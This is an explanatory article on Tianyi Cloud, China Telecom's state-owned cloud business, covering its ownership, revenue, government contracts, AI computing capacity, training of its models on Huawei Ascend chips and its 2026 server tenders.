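# Tianyi Cloud, China Telecom's state-owned cloud for government and AI computing

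## What is Tianyi Cloud, and who owns and runs it?

Tianyi Cloud (天翼云) is the cloud computing business of China Telecom, one of China's three state-owned telephone carriers. In English, it is also called CTyun or China Telecom Cloud. It rents computers, storage, networks and software to businesses, individuals and government departments, and it supplies a growing amount of computing power for artificial intelligence. The name refers both to the brand under which many parts of China Telecom sell cloud services and to a Beijing subsidiary, Tianyi Cloud Technology Co., Ltd. (天翼云科技有限公司), which is only one of the units behind the brand.

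### What a cloud provider sells

A cloud provider runs large numbers of computers and lets customers use portions of them over a network. China Telecom's annual report for 2025, *中国电信股份有限公司 2025 年年度报告* (2026), defines cloud computing as a technology that offers outside users the pooled capacity of clustered machines over the internet, elastically and on demand. "Elastically" means that a customer can take more capacity for a busy week and give it back afterwards.

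With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents servers, storage and network links, and installs whatever software it likes. Tianyi Cloud has offered a cloud server on its sales site, 天翼云, for RMB28.8 (about US$4) a year as a promotion. A cloud server is a share of a physical machine that software presents as a whole computer. With platform as a service (PaaS), the customer also rents software tools that run on the machines. For example, a firm adapting an AI model can use Tianyi Cloud's tools for developing, training and deploying models instead of setting up its own.

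China Telecom uses both terms more broadly than usual. It counts its optical, mobile and satellite networks as part of the IaaS layer, and it puts Xirang, its platform for scheduling computing power, in the PaaS layer. It adds layers for data, models and finished applications above these.

Much of the AI side of the business depends on accelerators, chips that perform thousands of calculations at once, while an ordinary processor handles only a few. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known example, and Huawei's Ascend is a Chinese one. Chinese companies and officials use the term "intelligent computing" (智算) for work done on these chips, such as training a language model, to distinguish it from work on general-purpose servers, such as running a payroll system.

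This capacity is usually measured in EFLOPS. FLOPS stands for floating-point operations per second, roughly the number of calculations a machine can do each second on numbers with a decimal point, and one EFLOPS is a billion billion (10^18) of them. The figure assumes that every chip is fully busy, which rarely happens. It also depends on the number format, because the same chip can usually do more operations per second on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones. China's industry ministry specifies the 16-bit format, FP16, for its total for the three carriers. Where China Telecom reproduces that total, the Chinese explanation of the unit works out to 10^20 operations per second, which is 100 times too large.

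### The chain of ownership

The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees companies owned by China's central government, is at the top of the ownership chain. The listed company, China Telecom Corporation Limited, names SASAC as its "actual controller", the term in Chinese securities rules for whoever ultimately controls a listed company. SASAC's control runs through China Telecom Group, the state-owned parent, which dates from April 1995. The Group founded the listed company in 2002 and held 63.90% of its shares at the end of 2025. The listed company holds 89% of the Tianyi Cloud subsidiary.

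The Group's economic interest in the subsidiary is about 57%, the product of the two stakes. Its control is firmer than one might infer from that figure, because it owns a majority of the company that owns a much larger majority of the subsidiary.

China Telecom's shares trade in Shanghai and Hong Kong, according to its *Company Profile*. Outside investors therefore own part of Tianyi Cloud indirectly, but some of those investors are also state-owned. Investment companies belonging to Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Fujian provinces together held about 9.6% of the listed company at the end of 2025.

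China Telecom describes itself as independent of its parent, the Group, in business, assets and finance, and reports that the Group has not exceeded its rights as a shareholder. However, Ke Ruiwen heads the Group and is also chairman and chief executive of the listed company. In 2025 the Group and its other subsidiaries provided China Telecom with RMB18.3 billion of construction and engineering design, and RMB23.4 billion of ancillary services such as equipment repair and some customer service. The Group also lets the listed company use the China Telecom name free of charge.

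Shareholders outside the listed company own the remaining 11% of the cloud subsidiary. China Telecom reports no indirect stake, and its table of main subsidiaries shows only its own holdings, so the table does not identify these shareholders. Two other central state companies, China Electronics and CETC, co-hosted a cloud conference with SASAC, China Telecom and the Fujian government in July 2022, according to a Tianyi Cloud news page, 天翼云 (2022). That does not on its own show that they own shares. Wallstreetcn's *The first central enterprise AI unicorn emerges!* (2026) reports that four "national-level" strategic investors had bought into China Telecom's separate AI subsidiary, which is easy to confuse with the cloud subsidiary because China Telecom also owns 89% of it.

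### Founding and leadership

The technical work behind Tianyi Cloud goes back at least to 2012. *2024年北京市科学技术奖提名公示内容*, a notice from the government of Beijing's Dongcheng district (北京市东城区人民政府) about a nomination for a 2024 science prize, includes a list of patents. The subsidiary owns two of them, for managing server resources and clusters of servers, and their patent numbers show that the applications date from 2012. Patents can change hands, so these dates don't establish how old the company is.

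The brand was in use by 2020, when Tianyi Cloud and ZStack, a Shanghai software company, released three products together, according to 天翼云's company news item *中国电信投资ZStack,聚焦国产化云平台* (2021). The subsidiary was operating under its present name by July 2023, when Guang Xiaoming was its deputy general manager and chief technology officer, according to another news item (天翼云, 2023). Both the brand and the subsidiary may well be older.

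Hu Zhiqiang was general manager of Tianyi Cloud in March 2021. The 2024 prize nomination, for a cloud system built on domestic technology, lists Hu first and Guang second among 15 people, which suggests that both were still senior. The nomination does not show what posts they held, and it is too old to show who leads the subsidiary at the end of 2026.

The leadership of the listed company is better documented. In March 2026 its board included, alongside Ke, Liu Guiqing, president and chief operating officer, and Tang Ke, an executive vice president. Tang had told partners at the 2022 cloud conference that Tianyi Cloud would take on the mission of a "national team" in cloud services. The phrase is common in China for companies that the state expects to lead a strategic industry.

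### How the work is divided

China Telecom's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* distinguishes between "provincial companies" and "professional companies". A provincial company runs the telephone business in one province and has district and county offices beneath it. A professional company manages one product line nationwide. The Tianyi Cloud subsidiary is the professional company for cloud, and it develops the platform and its software. The provincial companies sell and deliver the cloud services and look after local sites.

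China Telecom reported two reforms for 2025 that suggest how the parts work together. One improved the procedure professional companies use to respond to requests from the provinces. The other extended a delivery process built around a central cloud platform to district and county companies. A county hospital moving its records to Tianyi Cloud would therefore likely deal with the local telephone company, while engineers at the subsidiary maintain the underlying platform.

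China Telecom's accounts fit this division in outline, though the figures cover telephones and broadband as well as cloud. None of the 18 main subsidiaries it lists is a provincial telephone company, which suggests that the provincial operations are mostly branches of the listed company itself. At the end of 2025 the listed company, without its subsidiaries, held RMB383.8 billion of the RMB415.7 billion in fixed assets, such as buildings, cables and machines, on the consolidated balance sheet, or 92%. It accounted for only about half of research and development expenses, RMB7.7 billion out of RMB15.6 billion, so the subsidiaries do far more of the development than their share of the assets would suggest.

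The subsidiary is still substantial, with registered capital of RMB4.764 billion, the largest on the list after those of China Telecom's finance and investment companies. Cloud customers may also deal with China Telecom's other professional companies. In the last quarter of 2025, China Telecom's finance company issued 32 guarantees, worth a total of RMB42.1 million, for three other subsidiaries that carry out technology projects. Most were performance bonds, which protect a customer if a contractor fails to deliver, and some covered branches in Hebei, Guangxi, Liaoning and Guizhou. The guarantees are not specific to cloud projects, but they show that a contract with "China Telecom" can be with any of several companies.

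China Telecom's AI models come from another professional company, China Telecom Artificial Intelligence Technology (Beijing) Co., Ltd., which has registered capital of RMB3 billion. It builds the Xingchen (星辰) family of language, speech and image models, and publishes the language models under the name TeleChat. China Telecom reported that the company had completed its first sale of new shares to strategic investors. Tianyi Cloud provides computing power and a place to sell models, including those of outside developers. The five large models it has featured by name in the menu of its sales site came from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

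### The in-house software

Three programs make up the core of Tianyi Cloud's own software. TeleCloudOS is the cloud operating system, which pools many servers and allots their capacity to customers. China Telecom announced version 5.0, for training and running large models and hosting AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), in its *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026). CTyunOS is an operating system for individual servers, and TeleDB is a database.

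CTyunOS passed China's national security and reliability assessment in 2025, and TeleDB passed it in the first half of 2026. Some products under the brand did not begin in-house. The three joint products of 2020 included a private cloud, which serves a single customer, and a tool for managing several clouds at once. A China Telecom investment company bought a stake in ZStack in 2021.

### What the published figures describe

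Most published numbers about Tianyi Cloud describe China Telecom as a whole rather than the subsidiary. China Telecom treats its entire business as one operating segment, and its note on subsidiaries lists each one's capital and ownership but not its revenue or profit. When the company announces "revenue from China Telecom Cloud", it means sales under the brand, whichever unit made them.

It is hard to tell exactly what that category includes. For the first half of 2026, China Telecom reported cloud revenue of RMB61.8 billion, about twice the RMB31.1 billion for its whole "Intelligence Business", which covers computing power, platforms, data, models and intelligent applications. The cloud figure must therefore include much revenue that the company books under other headings.

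KPMG gave China Telecom's 2025 financial statements a clean opinion, but that opinion does not cover the cloud revenue and computing capacity figures, which appear in the management discussion. The audited notes combine revenue from cloud services, data centres, digital platforms and leased lines in a single line.

China Telecom's total revenue for 2025 is RMB523.9 billion in its Shanghai annual report and RMB529.6 billion in its Hong Kong results announcement, although service revenue and net profit are the same in both. Anyone calculating the cloud's share of the company's business has to take the cloud figure and the company total from the same document.

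## How large is it among Chinese clouds, and what does it do for governments?

Tianyi Cloud has the highest revenue of the clouds run by China's three state telephone carriers. China Telecom reported cloud revenue of RMB120.7 billion (about US$17.5 billion) for 2025. Amazon, the world's largest cloud provider, had cloud revenue of US$128.7 billion that year, about seven times as much, according to *云计算产业发展研究报告（2026年）* (2026), an industry survey by the state research institute 中国信息通信研究院 (CAICT).

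### Revenue and growth

| Period | Cloud revenue (RMB billion) | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 97.2 | 67.9% |
| 2024 | 113.9 | 17.1% |
| 2025 | 120.7 | 6.0% |
| First half of 2026 | 61.8 | 7.8% |

The 67.9% figure comes from an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026). The later growth rates and the 2023 revenue also appear in *突传裁员30%、降薪过万、校招劝退？* (2026), an article by 新浪科技, the technology desk of the Chinese portal Sina. The 2024 amount is calculated from the 2023 revenue and the growth rate.

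In March 2023 China Telecom's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, forecast that its cloud revenue would reach RMB100 billion that year. In April he raised the forecast to "more than" RMB100 billion, and in August he stood by the target even though first-half revenue was less than half of it. The company missed the target by RMB2.8 billion and passed RMB100 billion in 2024. China Mobile's cloud also passed RMB100 billion that year, as 宋 and 陈 (2025) reported in the trade newspaper China Electronics News.

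The slight acceleration in 2026 is weaker evidence of a recovery than it seems, because revenue in the first half was slightly lower than in the previous six months. Growth of 7.8% to RMB61.8 billion implies revenue of about RMB57.3 billion in the first half of 2025, which leaves about RMB63.4 billion for the second half. The drop may be seasonal. In the related market for private and hybrid clouds, about 70% of 2025 sales came in the second half, according to figures from the research firm IDC in 快科技's *中国混合云市场首破千亿！华为拿下最大份额* (2026).

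Tianyi Cloud's revenue grew by 6% in 2025, much more slowly than China's whole cloud market, which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信息通信研究院) estimates grew by 29%, to RMB1,069.2 billion. Dividing Tianyi Cloud's revenue by the market total gives a share of about 14% for 2024 and 11% for 2025. These shares are rough because the academy and China Telecom define cloud differently, but the definitions probably don't explain all of the 23-percentage-point gap in growth. The academy reports that the internet companies' clouds gained market share, while the carriers shifted their focus from expansion to better returns.

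The other carriers probably slowed down too. 工业和信息化部's *2025年我国电信业务总量同比增长9.1%* (2026), the industry ministry's annual summary, reports that the telecom industry's revenue from cloud, big data, data centres, mobile Internet of Things and similar businesses grew only slightly, to RMB450.8 billion. Caixin's *China's Telecom Industry Stalls as Traditional Revenue Dries Up* (2026) similarly concludes that the industry's once-promising digital ventures have lost momentum.

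### What "cloud revenue" includes

The cloud figure covers much more than rented computing. In the first half of 2026, it was RMB30.7 billion more than the revenue of China Telecom's entire Intelligence Business, which includes computing power and platforms, so at least that much must come from elsewhere in the accounts.

Some of it could be equipment sales and other items that the company leaves out of its "principal businesses", but those came to only RMB16.4 billion. Even if all of that were cloud revenue, another RMB14.3 billion would have to come from the Communications Business, which covers mobile service, fixed lines, Internet of Things connections and satellite services. The lines that link customers to their rented servers are a likely source, but China Telecom does not break the figure down.

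China Telecom's 2025 revenue categories lead to the same conclusion. Its Industrial Digitalisation business, which sells digital services to companies and governments, had revenue of RMB147.3 billion. Of this, RMB63 billion was "resource-based", which covers data centres, dedicated lines, Internet of Things connections and customised 5G networks. The remaining RMB84.3 billion is RMB36.4 billion less than the reported cloud revenue. Adding back all RMB34.5 billion of data centre revenue still leaves a gap of almost RMB2 billion.

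Industrial Digitalisation revenue then fell by 6.6% in the first half of 2026, to RMB69.9 billion, as The Standard reported, while cloud revenue rose. A tax change explains at most part of the fall. In January 2026 the value-added tax rate on internet access and some other services rose from 6% to 9%. If prices including tax stay the same, the increase lowers reported revenue from those services by about 2.8%, which is less than half of the decline, and it did not apply to everything in the category.

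If all cloud revenue were part of Industrial Digitalisation, revenue from the rest of that business would have fallen from about RMB17.5 billion to RMB8.1 billion in a year. That is implausible because data-centre revenue, also part of that business, grew by 9.3%. The cloud figure probably overlaps with data-centre revenue, includes revenue from other parts of the company, or both. China Telecom may also have reclassified existing sales as cloud, which would raise cloud revenue without new sales, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

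China Telecom's revenue labels are easy to confuse. 张 (2026), in *中国电信2026年半年报*, lists the RMB61.8 billion among the highlights of the Intelligence Business, even though that business's total revenue is smaller than this figure. China Telecom also reported RMB12.3 billion of "intelligent revenue" for 2025, a narrower category that covers only AI and intelligent computing services for customers.

More recent results include no new cloud figure, and *中国电信：2026年第三季度净利润66.2亿元* (杨, 2026) repeats the half-year one. The Intelligence Business took in RMB46.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 12.9% of revenue from principal businesses, according to *中国电信前10月智能服务收入超80亿元 将建设GW级算力园区* (财新网, 2026).

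### Market share and rivals

China Telecom claims second place in China for IaaS on public clouds, whose machines many customers share, and a place in the top three for IaaS and PaaS combined. It cites IDC's tracking report for the third quarter of 2025 but gives only ranks, not market shares, so readers can't tell how far it is behind the leader.

A November 2026 trade-press article, *独家：中国电信天翼云公司年度领导班子考核又获优 果真毫无悬念！* (吴, 2026), ranks Tianyi Cloud second to Alibaba in public-cloud IaaS. It also reports that Tianyi Cloud's combined share of IaaS and PaaS rose again in the first half of 2026, and that Tianyi Cloud widened its lead over the China Mobile and China Unicom clouds. These claims deserve only modest weight because the article celebrates the subsidiary's managers and gives the 2024 revenue figure, RMB113.9 billion, as the figure for 2025.

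The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信息通信研究院) names five leaders in each of two markets for 2025. Its lists are independent of IDC and draw on company accounts, interviews and its own assessments of cloud providers.

| Provider | Among the leaders in public-cloud IaaS | Among the leaders in PaaS |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes |
| Tianyi Cloud | Yes | Yes |
| Tencent | Yes | Yes |
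| China Mobile | Yes | No |
| Huawei | Yes | No |
| Baidu | No | Yes |
| Volcano Engine (ByteDance) | No | Yes |

Tianyi Cloud comes second in the institute's IaaS list and fifth in its PaaS list, but the order may mean nothing, because the institute names the leading companies without ranking them when market data are unclear. The lists still support the claim that Tianyi Cloud is one of the main providers of public-cloud infrastructure. They also show it as the only carrier among the leaders in both markets.

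The institute values the IaaS market at RMB520.9 billion in 2025, counting computing, storage and network resources but not content delivery, which keeps copies of web pages and videos close to users. Tianyi Cloud's entire reported revenue would be 23% of that total, but its actual share should be lower because much of the revenue comes from outside this market.

This is also why a provider can rank differently by revenue and by market share. Suppose a hospital pays China Telecom for a private cloud and a fibre line to reach it. China Telecom may count the whole sale as cloud revenue, but none of it belongs in a ranking of public-cloud IaaS. IDC tracks private and hybrid clouds as a separate market. Huawei had the largest share of that market in the second half of 2025, according to 快科技. It was worth RMB145.2 billion over the full year.

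IDC also tracks dedicated clouds, in which a provider reserves equipment for a single customer. According to 新华网's promotional article *联通云持续领跑专属云市场* (2026), China Unicom was among the top three in this market in the first half of 2026, and its dedicated-cloud business grew by 33.2%. China Unicom appears in neither of the institute's lists. Most large providers can find a market in which they rank near the top, because there are several to choose from.

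The PaaS market grew by 67% in 2025, against 24% for IaaS, though at RMB173.6 billion it was only a third the size of the IaaS market. Companies known for software and AI models, such as Baidu and ByteDance, are strong in PaaS but not among the leaders in IaaS. Tianyi Cloud ranks lower when IDC adds the two markets together, which suggests that it depends more on the slower-growing IaaS market.

### How a government cloud works

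A government cloud is shared computing infrastructure on which the departments of a province or city run systems such as business licensing and school admissions. Typically one office holds a tender for all the departments. It publishes a budget and a list of services, such as processing capacity, storage, backup and technical support, and bidders quote prices.

In a common arrangement, the contractor buys and owns the machines, and the government pays for the capacity its departments use. Some governments own the hardware and hire a contractor to run it. The government owns the data either way, but moving hundreds of systems to another company's machines is slow and risky. This gives the existing contractor an advantage when the contract comes up for renewal.

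Cloud platforms that serve Communist Party and government bodies also face a security assessment, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other central agencies introduced in 2019. Assessors examine the operator's finances, the staff who can reach customers' data, the supply chain and how easily a customer could move its data elsewhere. Approval applies to a particular platform, so it does not automatically cover the company's other platforms. Tianyi Cloud's server operating system and database passed a separate national assessment, which concerns individual software products.

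Being a carrier helps China Telecom sell cloud services to governments, because it already runs lines into their offices and has city and county staff who can visit a department when something breaks. The company counts local service and customised delivery among its strengths. It also sells local governments AI applications for fire prevention and market supervision.

China Telecom's managers also move between the cloud subsidiary and the company's local branches. Li Yunzhuang, whom China Telecom made an executive vice president in August 2026, has been deputy general manager of the subsidiary and has run the Hainan and Zhejiang branches, according to 张. Zeng Weimin, one of the subsidiary's deputy general managers, used to run China Telecom's business in the city of Ningbo, 吴 reports. Such managers are likely to know the officials who buy government clouds.

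These advantages help against Alibaba or Tencent, but much less against the other carriers, which have local branches too. 宋 and 陈 observe that the three carriers often make similar plans because they have similar backgrounds and overlapping customers. According to 新华网, China Unicom supports provincial government clouds in Liaoning, Shandong and Sichuan by hosting systems centrally and providing day-to-day operating support.

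### A contract for one fen

A low enough price can also outweigh a local presence. When Xiamen, a port city in Fujian province, sought cloud services for its government extranet, the network that connects its departments, Tencent Cloud won with a bid of one fen (RMB0.01). *AI时代的云计算，少数派繁荣* (巨潮WAVE, 2026) reproduces the award notice and treats the bid as an extreme case of the price war that Alibaba and Tencent took to its peak from 2017. Providers' basic infrastructure was so similar that they could compete only on price.

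One fen can't cover the cost of running a city's systems, so Tencent presumably expected to profit in another way, perhaps from later contracts or from having a well-known government customer. A contract's value may therefore be a poor measure of the computing it involves. In a ranking by contract value, winning Xiamen would have added almost nothing to Tencent's total.

### Tianyi Cloud's place in the government market

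China Telecom's best-known figure for its government work is "over 250 prefecture-level cities", out of just under 300 in China. Prefecture-level cities are the tier below provinces. The figure counts cities where two software products, the Xingchen Smart Government Platform and the Xingchen Smart City Platform, help customers with tasks such as market regulation and running city services. It is not a count of city governments hosted on Tianyi Cloud.

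A city could use one of these products in a single department while another company runs its government cloud. China Telecom similarly counts over 160 cities for its education platform and over 120 for its healthcare platform. In its 2026 interim results, the company also reported that 30 cities had local "intelligent-cloud city platforms", which combine computing power with AI models. These are closer to a cloud for a whole city, but China Telecom was still developing the platforms and their business model.

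Neither Tianyi Cloud's revenue nor its public-cloud rankings measure its share of the government market. The rankings compare providers by type of service, not type of customer, so its second place in public-cloud IaaS could come mostly from businesses. That ranking also leaves out private and dedicated clouds, which many government systems run on. Tianyi Cloud's size and network of local branches make it a plausible contender for the largest share of government clouds, but calling it the leader would require its share of government spending or a count of provincial and city contracts.

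### Unpaid bills and staff cuts

A cloud company that relies on local governments risks being paid late, because their budgets can tighten after a contract begins. China Telecom's accounts are consistent with this problem but do not prove it. Customers and business partners owed the company RMB92.6 billion at the end of June 2026, up 36% from RMB67.9 billion six months earlier, while its half-year revenue fell 4% from a year earlier. The company also raised its allowance for debts it may not collect from RMB14.7 billion to RMB20.8 billion.

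More reassuringly, the debts did not get older on average as they grew. Bills more than a year old made up about 25% of the total on both dates. Some of the increase may be seasonal, if many customers settle their accounts before the end of the year. The figures cover telephone and broadband customers as well as cloud customers, and the company does not say how much local governments owe.

Reports of job cuts at Tianyi Cloud are harder to assess. In August 2026, 新浪科技 interviewed current and former employees. One at the Beijing headquarters estimated that about 30% of staff across the business had left, counting both resignations and job cuts. Employees also said the company had reduced allowances, imposed strict performance reviews and pushed out new graduates with compensation. Tianyi Cloud had not answered the reporters' questions when the article appeared.

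The 30% figure is one employee's guess, and the accounts differ. A worker in Sichuan had seen no layoffs nearby, only lower pay and less hiring. The headquarters employee rejected an online rumour that everyone's pay had fallen by RMB10,000 a month. The interviews do support the claim that conditions had worsened in at least some offices, and several employees attributed this to weaker business results.

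The latest company-wide staff numbers that 新浪科技 cites for China Telecom are for 2025, so they cannot be used to confirm a staff cut in 2026. In 2025 the company and its subsidiaries added 237 people overall. Research and product development gained almost 4,000, while sales lost about 1,000 and network operations and maintenance lost about 3,200.

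## How much AI computing power does it have, and on whose chips?

China Telecom owned 70.8 EFLOPS of AI computing power in mid-2026, up from 46 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. These totals cover the whole company, and its results do not break them down by chip maker or country of origin. Its newest large language models run on Huawei's Ascend accelerators, but some of the AI servers it set out to buy in 2023 and 2024 were not Chinese.

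### Owned and accessed capacity

| Source | Self-owned (EFLOPS) | Self-owned plus accessed (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 annual results | 46 | 91 |
| 2026 interim results | 70.8 | 118.8 |

The larger totals include other organisations' machines that are connected to Xirang, China Telecom's scheduling platform. If a university connects its own cluster to Xirang, for example, the cluster counts towards the 118.8 EFLOPS but not the 70.8. 中金在线's *和众汇富研究手记：258亿电信超节点集采落地* (2026), an investment commentary, mistakenly gives 118.8 EFLOPS as the company's own capacity.

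Almost all the recent growth came from machines China Telecom owns. It added 24.8 EFLOPS of its own in six months, an increase of 54%, while accessed capacity rose only from about 45 to 48 EFLOPS.

### What 70.8 EFLOPS could mean in chips

The number of chips depends on which ones China Telecom uses. Huawei's Ascend 910C is usually rated at about 0.8 petaflops (0.0008 EFLOPS) in the 16-bit format, and the older 910B at about 0.32, so 70.8 EFLOPS would take about 88,500 of the newer chips or 221,000 of the older ones. China Telecom probably uses a mixture, since Xirang supports more than 20 types of chip, although some of those chips may belong to other owners.

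China Telecom does not state which number format it used to calculate its total. Many accelerators perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a total measured in 8-bit operations would require about half as many chips as the same total measured in 16-bit operations.

The three state carriers' published figures also conflict with the industry ministry's. China Telecom reported 46 EFLOPS and China Unicom 45 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, and China Mobile had reported 33.3 EFLOPS in the middle of that year. These add up to 124.3 EFLOPS, but the ministry's 16-bit total for all three is 94.4 EFLOPS. Subtracting China Telecom's and China Unicom's figures from the ministry's total would leave China Mobile with 3.4 EFLOPS, about a tenth of what it had reported months earlier.

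At least one carrier must therefore be counting differently from the ministry, perhaps by using another number format or including rented machines. Until the carriers publish their methods, ranking them by EFLOPS means little. China Telecom's figures are more useful for tracking its growth, if its method has stayed the same.

### Clusters and the gigawatt campus

In mid-2026 China Telecom had four clusters, each with 10,000 GPUs connected so that they could work on one job. It described the clusters as "heterogeneous", meaning that they use more than one kind of chip. If all 40,000 GPUs were as fast as a 910C, they would supply about 32 EFLOPS, less than half the company's total. The rest must be in smaller installations, such as the provincial pools in Beijing and Jiangsu that China Telecom built for inference (running finished models).

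By December the company had six domestic clusters of that size, according to IT之家's report (2026) on a speech by China Telecom's chairman, Ke Ruiwen. The mid-year figure was not limited to domestic chips, so the company may not have built exactly two clusters in those five months.

China Telecom also reported a 94% utilisation rate for its AI computing, but did not define the term. The rate probably measures how much of the capacity customers have rented or jobs have reserved. It is very unlikely to mean that the chips ran at 94% of their theoretical speed, because accelerators spend much of a large training run waiting for data or for each other. Demand has grown, with revenue from AI computing rising by 95% in the first half of 2026.

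In the same speech, Ke announced plans to add a gigawatt-scale data-centre campus to the 16 existing campuses of around 100 megawatts each. These figures measure electrical power, which limits how many chips a site can run but does not show how many it has. 财新网 reported that China Mobile had already announced plans for seven gigawatt-scale data centres.

### How a super-node works

Large AI models don't fit on one accelerator chip, so engineers divide the model and its training data among thousands of them. The chips must exchange results many times during each training step, and slow connections leave these expensive chips idle.

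An ordinary AI server often contains eight accelerators connected by fast links, but data sent to another server crosses a slower network. A super-node extends the fast links across many servers and gives their memory shared addresses, so one accelerator can read data in another's memory almost as if it were in its own. Software can then treat the whole group as a single machine.

Engineers build a larger cluster by connecting several super-nodes through a slower network. Where possible, the software keeps the most frequent exchanges inside each super-node and sends only occasional, combined updates between them.

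This design is particularly useful to Chinese buyers because it can partly make up for weaker individual chips, as the brokerage Huachuang Securities argues in 程's *运营商智算集采放量 超节点产业链加速扩容* (2026). It doesn't make each chip faster, and using more chips to make up for weaker ones usually takes more electricity and connections. China Telecom reports that it built China's first commercial super-node cluster, in the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong.

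### Training Xing-4.1 on Ascend chips

Ke said in December that China Telecom had trained its Xing-4.1 language model on a super-node cluster of about 10,000 Ascend 910C accelerators, using Huawei's MindSpore software. He also said the model ranked among the leading Chinese general-purpose models for coding and for agents. IT之家 attributes the ranking to "authoritative" tests but does not name them.

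*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a technical report from China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes training a related model with 285 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. The main training run used 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. At 0.8 petaflops each, they would provide about 6.6 EFLOPS, or 9% of China Telecom's mid-2026 capacity.

One difficulty was getting the same results on different hardware. Computers round numbers, so adding the same values in a different order can give a slightly different answer, and these small differences can build up over a long training run. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes how engineers from China Telecom and Huawei looked for such errors. They started with a tiny model on a single device, then added devices and enlarged the model until the results diverged.

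Before one training run on thousands of devices, the team found that the training error followed different paths on two hardware platforms. The first calculation matched, which ruled out the model's basic structure as the cause, but the corrections to its parameters differed. The team traced the problem to weight decay, a routine that slightly shrinks the parameters during training, which the software frameworks applied differently. Fixing this brought the results on the two platforms into agreement. The project's models included one with more than a trillion parameters, trained on 8,192 Ascend devices.

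Another difficulty was idle time. A common way to fit a large model into memory is to give each group of accelerators a different set of layers. Batches of work pass through the groups in order, so some groups sit idle while the first batches enter and the last ones finish. *TeleChat to Xing4* gives an example with four groups and eight batches, where the theoretical idle time is 27%.

For the 285-billion-parameter model, the team removed the assembly line. Each super-node kept a complete copy of the model, divided among its accelerators. The accelerators gathered each layer over the fast internal links just before they needed it. Only the combined corrections had to cross the slower network between super-nodes. The team tested the change on 1,024 accelerators by measuring how long each training step took.

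| Configuration | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|
| Standard assembly line | 36.4 |
| Assembly line with less idle time | 34.2 |
| No assembly line | 31.8 |
| No assembly line, with less duplicated work in updating the model | 28.9 |

Removing the assembly line made training about 14% faster than the standard version, according to these times, although the same report's summary gives 16.1%. Two further changes cut the time per step by 6.9% and 15.2%, but the team tested them separately, so the savings can't simply be added.

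The chip also influenced the design of the model. The 910C is strong at multiplying large tables of numbers, but relatively weak at other arithmetic and moving data to and from memory. The team therefore chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which gave the chip larger multiplications and less work between them. Training ran about 10% faster. An ordinary server processor that was busy with other tasks could also hold up the rest of the cluster by sending work to its accelerator late.

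These reports are good evidence that China Telecom can train large models on Ascend chips, but weaker evidence of how efficient the chips are, because the measured gains compare one Ascend set-up with another and not with Nvidia hardware. The detailed timings also come from 1,024 accelerators, an eighth of the number in the main run. Liu and colleagues report "near-linear scaling" on thousands of devices, meaning that doubling the hardware nearly doubled the speed, but some of them work for Huawei, which has an interest in the result.

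China Telecom also had unusually close help from Huawei, its chip supplier. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), which covers earlier models, thanks two Huawei teams for engineering support on the Ascend cluster. A smaller customer without that help might find the same chips considerably harder to use.

### Where the investment is going

China Telecom plans to spend less overall in 2026 but more on computing. Its capital expenditure was RMB80.4 billion in 2025, and 中金在线 puts the 2026 plan at about RMB73 billion, with computing's share rising from 25% to 35%. That would increase computing investment from about RMB20 billion to about RMB26 billion.

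Spending in the first half of 2026 was ahead of that plan. Computing took 48% of the period's RMB32.4 billion, or about RMB15.6 billion, according to Eastmoney's *超节点招标密集落地 两大运营商超550亿元算力集采来袭* (2026). If China Telecom had spent all of this on the 24.8 EFLOPS it added, and the new chips were as fast as a 910C, each chip would have cost about RMB500,000. This is close to recent market prices, so the reported growth in capacity is at least plausible. The estimate is rough because computing investment can also include networks and buildings, and equipment may start running months after the company pays for it.

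In June 2026 China Telecom held a tender for 40,000 "high-performance servers" worth about RMB11.5 billion. Most were probably general-purpose machines, though a few could contain accelerators. The average price was about RMB287,000 per server, whereas the AI servers in a November tender could cost up to RMB4.9 million each, including related equipment. 智东西's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026) nevertheless presents the June tender as part of the carriers' AI buildout.

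### The November super-node tender

On 16 November 2026, China Telecom opened a tender for 5,248 AI servers and related equipment, with a maximum price of RMB25.788 billion including tax, 财新网 reported. 中金在线 describes it as the largest single super-node purchase by a Chinese carrier so far. The tender also includes 374 network switches, 110 storage units, and installation and testing. It covers two designs, for clusters of up to 1,024 and 256 accelerators.

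Bids are due on 7 December, so no contract had been awarded as of 5 December. If two bidders win, the larger share will be about 60% or 70%, depending on how close their scores are. Only manufacturers can bid, and their equipment must pass a performance test as a working cluster before China Telecom accepts it. The contract runs until the end of 2027, and much of the spending may therefore fall outside the 2026 budget.

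The published accounts give the number of servers but not accelerators. The brokerage Guolian Minsheng estimated that China Mobile paid about RMB570,000 per accelerator, including switches and storage, in a similar tender in October. At that price, RMB25.788 billion would buy about 45,000 accelerators.

This estimate is probably too high, because the RMB570,000 price appears to exclude tax. A subsidiary of Dahua, a maker of surveillance equipment, won exactly a fifth of China Mobile's order and valued its share at RMB2.63 billion. A fifth of the reported total is about RMB2.33 billion. The subsidiary's figure is about 13% higher, which matches the standard rate of value-added tax on equipment. Adding the tax to the price reduces the estimate to about 40,000 accelerators.

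The number of servers gives a similar estimate. China Mobile bought 480 servers with eight Ascend accelerators each, or 3,840 in total, for its data centre in Hohhot, according to 快科技's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026). At eight per server, China Telecom's order would contain 41,984 accelerators. Prices vary, though. The Hohhot order and an earlier round together cost RMB3.35 billion for more than 10,000 accelerators, or less than RMB335,000 each.

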